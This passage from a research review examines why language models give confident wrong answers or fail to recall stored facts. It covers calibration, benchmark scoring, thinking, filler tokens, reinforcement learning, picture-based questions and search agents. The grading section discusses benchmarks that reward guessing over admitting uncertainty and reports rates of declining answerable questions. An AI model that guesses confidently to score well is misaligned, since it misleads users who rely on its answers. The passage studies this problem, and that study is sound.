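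Unless a threshold separates correct answers from errors perfectly, some errors will exceed it, so the existence of "certain" errors is not surprising in itself. The threshold can also be low. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, used a probability of 0.5 for Mistral 7B in one test, which few people would call certainty. About 20% of that model's errors exceeded it. In the version trained to follow instructions, however, about 20% of the errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

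Confident errors also do not prove that a model is badly calibrated, because a well-calibrated model is wrong one time in ten when its confidence is 90%. They are a small share of all answers about known facts. Mistral 7B got about 9% of the known facts in Natural Questions wrong after ordinary requests for help, and about 40% of those errors counted as certain by the first measure, which implies confident errors on roughly 4% of the facts it knew.

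Even so, uncertainty measures can't catch these errors. A system that withholds answers below a confidence threshold still gives every wrong answer above it, and raising the threshold also removes right answers, many of which have low confidence. Repeating the question helps little if its wording caused the error, since the model may well answer "Arctic fox" each time.

Rewording the question is more promising because different wordings led to partly different errors, though confident errors were more likely to persist across wordings. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, the sets of confident errors from two wordings overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for equally large random sets of the model's errors. Probes on the hidden states caught more confident errors than the certainty measures did, especially when Simhi and colleagues trained them on extra examples of such errors,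 but they still missed some.

### Missing or merely unrecalled

A confidence score describes the answer a model chose, not how close the model came to choosing another. Suppose two models identify the country of the Perito Moreno Glacier as Chile, each with a probability of 40%. The first gives the correct answer, Argentina, a probability of 35%, and the second gives it 1%. The first model came close to recalling the fact, while the second may never have stored it. Someone has to know the correct answer already to tell these two cases apart.

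High confidence in a wrong answer also doesn't show whether the model has stored the correct one. A model may have high confidence in "Arctic fox" even though it can produce the correct answer, "Polar bear". It may also have high confidence in a popular myth because its training text repeated the myth and never corrected it.

To compare the two kinds of failure, Simhi and colleagues calculated the average difference between hidden states for right and wrong answers and added it while the model answered. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had got wrong all six times. The second group probably includes stored facts too, because Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail direct questions about facts they have stored.

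Signals inside a model can predict an error without showing its cause. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a small Gemma chat model that distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 73.2%, before the model had written anything. The feature was also active on text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Vo and colleagues trained probes that only weakly distinguished facts the model didn't know from facts it knew but couldn't recall.

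A confidence score can help a user decide whether to check an answer, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to add the fact to the training data or make a stored fact easier to recall. For that, the developer needs to ask the model further questions, such as one that names the pictured entity or supplies part of the surrounding text.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the failure to decline questions on how developers test models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but possibly less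 than it gives a reasonable answer with invented details.

They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for declining, only when the model's probability of being right, p, is greater than the confidence target, t. With a target of 75%, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three. A model that is 80% sure therefore gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2.

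A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from the SimpleQA benchmark. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

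The researchers also gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and withheld its answer if it judged the two replies inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. Inconsistent replies therefore do not always mean that a model doesn't know the answer.

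Benchmark scores favour guessing, but this does not show that they caused models to guess. A benchmark changes a model's weights only if developers train on it or choose training methods by its results. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts that common benchmarks reward guessing, but argues that better scoring would not replace training for honesty. The results from *KGHaluBench* also count against the simple claim that benchmarks make models guess, because GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined half of its questions even though most benchmarks reward guessing.

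*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises the more radical objection that a language model can't detect when it lacks a basis for an answer, so rewarding "I don't know" would only teach it to produce those words in certain contexts. Ferrando and colleagues found that base models carry a signal that separates entities they can describe from those they can't, which contradicts the strong form of this claim. The Karpathy case supports a weaker form, that a model can't reliably tell when to decline, whatever the reward, if the signal tracks how familiar a name is more closely than whether facts are available.

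Models may also have useful information about their uncertainty and not act on it. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested whether fabricated evidence leads AI agents to answer unknowable questions. In one condition, the agents answered 54.0% of the time, but they answered with a probability at least 15 points away from 50% only 7.5% of the time. Most of their answers were therefore close to a coin flip. Prompts that described 50 as a coin flip, or offered "unknowable" as an option, suppressed the effect. Twelve frontier models in the study never declined an answerable question in 864 opportunities, so excessive caution is not a general habit of strong models.

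New scoring rules would not necessarily help models use more of the facts they have stored. A model with only a 30% chance of recalling a stored fact should decline to answer under a 75% confidence target, just as it should if it had never learned the fact. Penalties for wrong answers would reduce its errors but not improve its recall.

### Confidence in answers about pictures

A photograph adds a second source of uncertainty, because the model may be wrong about the entity as well as the fact. Suppose a model is 60% sure that a picture shows the Perito Moreno Glacier and 95% sure that this glacier is in Argentina. If all its other candidates are in other countries, its confidence in "Argentina" should be 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%. But once it has written "this is the Perito Moreno Glacier" in its thinking, it may answer with close to 95% confidence, as if the user had supplied the name. A wrong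 but famous name could also suppress the default refusal, as Karpathy's name did.

Two studies from 2025 that Vo and colleagues review suggest that multimodal models often don't take doubts about an image into account when they answer. Cheng and colleagues found that models rarely flagged artificially degraded medical images as poor, even when prompted to, and then gave wrong diagnoses. Shin and colleagues found overconfident wrong answers about degraded charts. Both studies concern what models can see, so they don't show whether models also stay confident when they recognise an entity but can't recall a fact about it.

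In Cohen and colleagues' test, LLaVA-1.5-7B was 17.7 points less accurate with pictures than with names. If the model were perfectly calibrated with names and its average confidence stayed the same with pictures, its expected calibration error (ECE) would rise from zero to at least 17.7 points.

Researchers could measure the effect by asking the same questions with the entity named and with it pictured, recording the model's confidence, and calculating the expected calibration error separately for pictures it recognised and pictures it didn't. Overconfidence only on the pictures it didn't recognise would mean that its confidence in the answer doesn't account for its uncertainty about the entity. If it were also overconfident on the pictures it recognised, its confidence would be failing to reflect how much harder it is to recall facts from a picture than from a name.

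## Thinking and training as ways to reach stored facts

Better scoring rules can make a model decline more questions, but they don't help it recall more facts. To improve recall, developers can let the model think before it answers, train it further or give it a search tool. Each method can raise accuracy by fixing a recall failure (bringing out a fact already in the weights), by supplying a fact the model lacked, or by making the model a better guesser. An accuracy score doesn't separate these effects, and the studies below differ in how well they separate them.

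### Thinking when there is nothing to work out

Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovers 40–65% of the stored facts that models trained to think can't recall directly. Thinking has an obvious use when a question has several steps, but it is less clear why it helps with a single fact, such as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, where there is nothing to deduce.

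Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the reason in three models that let users switch thinking on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected part of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If c out of n samples are right, the estimate is

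pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With five right answers in 100 samples, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is 42%.

Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and the advantage often grew with k. Thinking therefore produced correct answers that were hard to get without it, even over many attempts. However, pass@100 can also rise because a model spreads its guesses over more candidates. A hundred guesses at a year, for example, could easily include the right one. The four kinds of fact from EntityQuestions are better evidence because they have so many possible answers.

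About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step. Thinking did not help more on the more complex questions than on these, but there were too few complex questions to detect a modest difference.

### Filler in place of thinking

Researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. With this filler, accuracy on a single answer was 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, up from 20.6% with no thinking, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, up from 45.7%. The model also did better with the repeated filler than with a single "Let me think.", so the gain did not come only from switching on its thinking mode.

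The model gave 2019 as the year for Pennington without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking. Its thinking only restated the question and planned a web search that it couldn't run. The repeated filler also led to 2018, but a single "Let me think." led to a wrong answer. One example with answers a year apart proves little, because a model's answers vary between attempts, but the averages show the same effect.

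On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of adding filler grew until the input was about 2,000 tokens long and then declined at each longer length up to about 16,000.

With real thinking, the model averaged 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, after the researchers left out a few questions. For a single answer, filler produced roughly three-quarters of the gain on the first set and almost nine-tenths on the second. Gekhman and colleagues stress that filler never matches real thinking, but most of that shortfall must occur at higher values of k.

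Filler contains no information about Pennington, so it cannot have supplied the fact. The researchers suggest that extra tokens let a model get around its limited number of layers. That may be true when the model writes its own thinking. Inserted filler, like the numbers Greenblatt added to his questions, gives the model no more layers, but the extra tokens may let it do more look-ups in parallel.

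### Related facts in place of thinking

A second experiment tested whether the content of the thinking matters too. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the facts the smaller model had written while thinking. The researchers removed any that repeated the question or linked it to either the right answer or the model's own answer. They then gave the remaining facts to the smaller model with thinking switched off.

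One of the questions asked for the tenth king of Nepal:

| What the model had besides the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Jitari Malla |
| Its own thinking, which listed all ten kings | Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev (correct) |
| The facts from that thinking, without the one about the tenth king | Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev (correct) |
| Filler as long as those facts | Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king |

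On both sets of questions, the facts led to a much higher pass@k than filler of the same length and recovered most of the gain from thinking. They still beat filler after all facts mentioning the right answer were removed, but by a smaller margin.

Gekhman and colleagues call this effect factual priming, after the idea in psychology that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to retrieve. The facts came from the model's own weights, but related facts can also help a model guess. A model that knows the names of ten kings but not their order could find the tenth by elimination once it has listed the other nine. Elimination helps much less with finding a singer's record label, so the results on EntityQuestions are better evidence of recall.

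### When the facts are invented

A model can also write false facts while it thinks. The researchers checked each extracted fact using a version of Gemini with web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of attempts with only correct facts ended in the right answer, compared with 26.4% of attempts with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They plotted each question's success rate with false facts against its rate with correct facts only, and fitted lines with slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. A slope of 1 would mean that false facts made no difference. Some questions had as few as ten attempts of one kind. Random error in the rates on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even when there is no real difference, so these slopes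 probably overstate the effect.

A false fact in a model's thinking may also result from a wrong answer rather than cause it. A model that has already settled on the wrong singer will write facts that are false of the right one. Inserting one false fact into otherwise good thinking would show how much harm the fact itself does.

If the model had used only attempts whose facts were all correct, its expected accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified would have risen from 27.9% to 31.3%. But choosing those attempts requires a web search for every fact, and a system that can search the web could look up the answer directly.

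### Thinking for longer

Once a model has started to think, thinking longer does little to improve its accuracy on factual questions. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied how long 14 models thought about such questions. Most of the models were told to answer only when sure. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many thinking tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. On questions that needed several facts, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 3 to 5 points between the low and medium settings and then stopped rising.

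Wrong answers often became more common with more thinking. GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by more than 15 percentage points as its thinking grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, 95% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined when it thought less. In one case, its thinking went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" without any new evidence. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with more thinking, mainly because it declined more questions.

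Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the limit. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from the question. If A is the right answer to such a question, W the model's weights and Y the answer it gives, then

I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; W)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. However long the model thinks, its answer can't contain more information about the birthday than its weights do. This rules out thinking as a source of new arbitrary facts. It does not limit the repair of recall failures, where the weights already contain the answer.

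### Rewarding right answers

Developers train models to think mainly by rewarding correct solutions in mathematics and programming, which may not teach the models to use thinking to recall stored facts well. As a sign of this, Ma and Hewitt (2026) report in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that telling gpt-oss-20b to think step by step raised its accuracy on TriviaQA by 1.1 points, although it already thought before answering. The same instruction did not help it with mathematics.

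They then trained the model on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning. For each question, it wrote eight responses without access to any sources. A response earned 1 point if its answer matched a reference answer exactly, 0.5 if it contained one and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for the wrong format. Training then made each response more or less likely according to its advantage,

A(k) = r(k) − average reward of the eight responses

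If two of the eight responses score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so the two correct responses have an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method can therefore strengthen only answers that the model already produces at least occasionally.

The table compares this with fine-tuning on correct responses collected once from the original model. For StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, it shows exact matches. For the others, a second model first picked out a single answer from each response.

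| Dataset | Original | Fine-tuned on its own correct responses | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (two-step questions) | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| StrategyQA | 71.5% | 72.5% | 74.5% |

The gain on TriviaQA is the largest but the least informative, because training and test questions from the same collection can cover the same facts. The other gains show a more general improvement, though it helped very little with the rare facts in SimpleQA.

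Ma and Hewitt say that the trained model sometimes seems just to guess more accurately. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and then answered "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model went straight to Rudyard Kipling. A model of this size has very probably stored that fact, so this looks like better recall. When asked which country's largest hydroelectric plant is the Manuel M. Torres Dam, the trained model tried Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before returning to Mexico. This looks like guessing, but by then the model had also recalled the dam's full name and the river it stands on.

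### Training without thinking

Yang, Zang and colleagues (*Beyond Reasoning*, 2026) used similar training but had the models answer immediately. They also removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions, so the training can't have supplied the answers. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
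| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

The researchers sampled 128 answers to each question from the original models to see which errors the training corrected. On Natural Questions, training corrected about 52% of the errors on questions where 9 to 16 of the samples were right, and 6% to 13% where none were. The original models typically needed 16 or 32 attempts to find as many right answers as the trained models found in one or two. With 256 attempts, most of the difference disappeared.

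Yang and colleagues conclude that training turns stored answers that a model was unlikely to give into its most likely ones. The results fit this conclusion, but an answer that appears once in 256 attempts could also be a lucky guess. Choosing the most common of 32 answers from the original models helped only slightly, so the training did more than make the models' answers more consistent.

Some of the gain on Natural Questions may come from learning what kind of answer the dataset expects. In the main experiment, Llama was rewarded when another language model judged that its answer meant the same as the reference, and its accuracy rose to 46.4%. When the reward required an exact match, accuracy rose to only 32.1%. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to the rarity of exact matches, which left the model with few rewards to learn from.

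The hardest training questions were the most useful. Questions that a model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from training on all the data. The model still gave some right answers to these questions during training, and the reward made those answers more likely.

### Recalling common facts after practising on rare ones

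A more direct test of recall would train a model on facts it has not stored and test it on facts it has. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) tried this with Qwen3-8B in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*. For each PopQA question, they searched large text collections for passages that mention both the entity and the answer. They trained the model on questions with no such passages and tested it on questions with many, which covered other kinds of fact. The model had previously failed every training and test question three times.

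Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test questions from 0% to 10.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same training data raised it to only 0.96%. A model may get a question right on the fourth try by chance, so 0.96% is a rough estimate of the improvement to expect without better recall. For a large gain, the model also had to keep producing new responses as it changed. Fine-tuning it on its own correct answers raised accuracy to 2.4% when the researchers collected the answers once and to 9.6% when they collected them repeatedly.

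The model had probably read the test facts many times, so it may well have stored them. But if it had not stored the training facts, it could earn rewards in training only by guessing well, so it may have learned to guess better. Testing the trained model on other facts with no matching passages would settle this. If it also got 10% of those right, better guessing would explain the gain.

Instructions can produce some of the same benefit without training. Zhang and colleagues asked models what medical codes mean. For example, 57.95 means replacement of a urinary catheter. DeepSeek-V3 chose the right description 54.1% of the time when it answered directly, and 71.7% when told to first identify the code's chapter and then its section. Knowing the chapter may be enough to rule out the other options, so the model could be using what it knows about the chapter without recalling the particular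 code.

None of these studies shows that training can make every stored fact usable. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, fine-tuning could not make facts usable if the original training text always stated them in the same words and order. Reinforcement learning may also fail on such facts, because it works only if the model sometimes produces the right answer.

### Finding the detail that identifies a picture

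When a model is given a picture, its thinking can start from the wrong entity. Min and colleagues tested ways to correct this, using pictures whose subject a model had named correctly in one to seven of eight attempts. They took thinking that had led to a wrong name, cut it off just before the first wrong candidate, inserted a statement about the picture and let the model continue.

A general description of a painting of two apostles might mention two bearded men in reddish robes. A distinctive clue would be the two keys beside one of them, because keys are the traditional sign of Saint Peter. Across four models, inserting such clues raised the share of correct names by 13.3 percentage points compared with inserting nothing, while inserting general descriptions raised it by 2.1. When the inserted text came just after the wrong candidate, clues still raised the share by 7.2 points, but descriptions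 lowered it by 0.7.

GPT-6.1 Sol proposed the clues after seeing the right answer, and the researchers kept only those from which GPT-6 Luna could name the entity without the picture. The experiment therefore shows that the models had stored what the clues mean and could use that knowledge once someone pointed the clues out, but not that they could have found the clues themselves.

ClueRL, the training method that Min and colleagues propose, tries to teach this. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives every token in a response the same advantage, based on the final answer. ClueRL gives extra credit to the tokens that state a clue:

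A(t) = A_answer + λ × (L / S) × A_clue if token t is part of a clue

A(t) = A_answer otherwise

Here A_clue compares responses to the same picture by whether they state a clue, L is the average response length, and S is the number of clue tokens. With L = 1,000, S = 20 and λ = 0.7, the clue's advantage is multiplied by 35, so a short clue still has an effect in a long response. A response that notices the keys but names the wrong saints can still earn credit for the keys, while the rest of it is penalized.

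The table shows average accuracy on three sets of naming questions and three sets of factual questions. Training used only naming questions, and none of the training pictures showed an entity from the tests.

| Training | Names, 4B model | Names, 9B model | Facts, 4B model | Facts, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 35.6% | 43.7% | 50.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.8% | 36.8% | 45.1% | 51.0% |
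| ClueRL | 34.5% | 37.7% | 45.7% | 51.9% |

More than half of the improvement in naming comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the localised reward adds 0.7 to 0.9 points. In a separate comparison on validation data, this reward added 3.5 points for the smaller model, but the researchers had also used that data to choose λ.

Clues explain only part of the gain. On WorldVQA, the smaller model improved by 2.3 points on pictures with a known clue and by 1.0 on the others. Only 30% of the pictures had a known clue, so about half the total gain came from the others. Min and colleagues suggest that the model learned to inspect details more closely in general.

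The training can't have taught the model the names of the test entities, and a lucky guess is unlikely when a picture could show almost anything, so the model probably improved by using stored knowledge more reliably. After ClueRL, the 9B model named 794 of 2,264 pictures correctly in all eight attempts, up from 693. Knowledge editing instead gives the model a missing name, but in experiments by Nikandrou and colleagues this seldom made facts about the pictured thing available.

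### Why the gains are small for regional dishes

Thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by about seven points on SimpleQA-Verified and 11 on EntityQuestions, where every question names its subject. In Zeng and colleagues' test of regional Chinese cuisines, an instruction to think step by step raised accuracy from pictures by less than two points.

The comparison exaggerates the contrast because two of the three models could already think before they received the instruction. Their small gains resemble the effect Zhao and colleagues found for longer thinking with text. Gemma 4 26B had first answered with just a letter, so its result is closer to a test of thinking against no thinking, and it gained only 1.7 points.

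The instruction began with identifying the dish. If a model names the wrong dish, it will recall facts about the wrong dish. The rest of its thinking then resembles the general descriptions that Min and colleagues inserted after a wrong candidate, and those descriptions did not help. If this explanation is right, thinking should help more with dishes that a model can name unaided.

### Looking the answer up

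A search tool puts the fact in the prompt, so the model no longer needs to recall it. *RAVENEA* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions about pictures from eight countries. A retrieval system used each picture to find a relevant Wikipedia article. With the best retrieval system, average accuracy across 17 models rose from 67.1% to 73.3%.

Three small models account for most of that average gain. Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 37.8% to 69.4%, while GPT-4.1 went from 86.6% to 86.1%. Larger models may already have stored most of the Wikipedia facts relevant to these pictures. Retrieval can also lower scores, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B fell from 62.7% to 50.2%. Random letters or unrelated articles generally helped less than relevant articles, so the benefit did not come merely from a longer prompt, unlike the benefit from repeating "Let me think."

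A model that runs its own searches has to work out what information it lacks. *Learning to Search*, a 2026 paper on search agents, describes agents that search by image when they can't identify the entity, and by text when they recognise it but lack the fact. *Securing the Floor and Raising the Ceiling*, another 2026 paper, uses a prompt that tells the model to search by image only if it can't confidently identify what the picture shows. This relies on the model's confidence being well calibrated. When Qwen3.5-9B mistook the Dead Sea for the Sea of Galilee, it called the lake's shape "iconic". A model that confident would skip the image search and look up facts about the wrong lake.

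An image search can also return nothing useful. *SimpleSearch-VL*, a third paper from 2026, includes a question illustrated by a generic picture of songwriting. The search found only general pages about songwriting, and the agent followed a plausible lead to Taylor Swift's induction into the Songwriters Hall of Fame. The right answer was Ben Peters. In another case, the agent used search to correctly identify the musician Dan Reeder, but then chose the wrong song when it compared his track lists.

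Some answers are visible only in another picture, such as what a person wore at a particular event. For questions of this kind in *Beyond Entity Recognition*, image searches made up 76.4% of the agent's tool calls. But many search systems drop the pictures they find and give the model only text. *WeAgent-MMSearch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that keeps the pictures, and a benchmark of 150 tasks that pairs each question with the picture needed to answer it. With this pairing, researchers can tell whether an agent failed to find the picture or misread it.

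Search helps least when the model doesn't detect that anything is missing. An image search would probably have identified the cartoon book in the MM-OPERA example as *Sanmao*, and a text search for that name with "Sahara" would have led to the writer. But Gemini 1.5 Flash had already produced a fluent story about children in the desert, and nothing in that story indicated that a search was needed.
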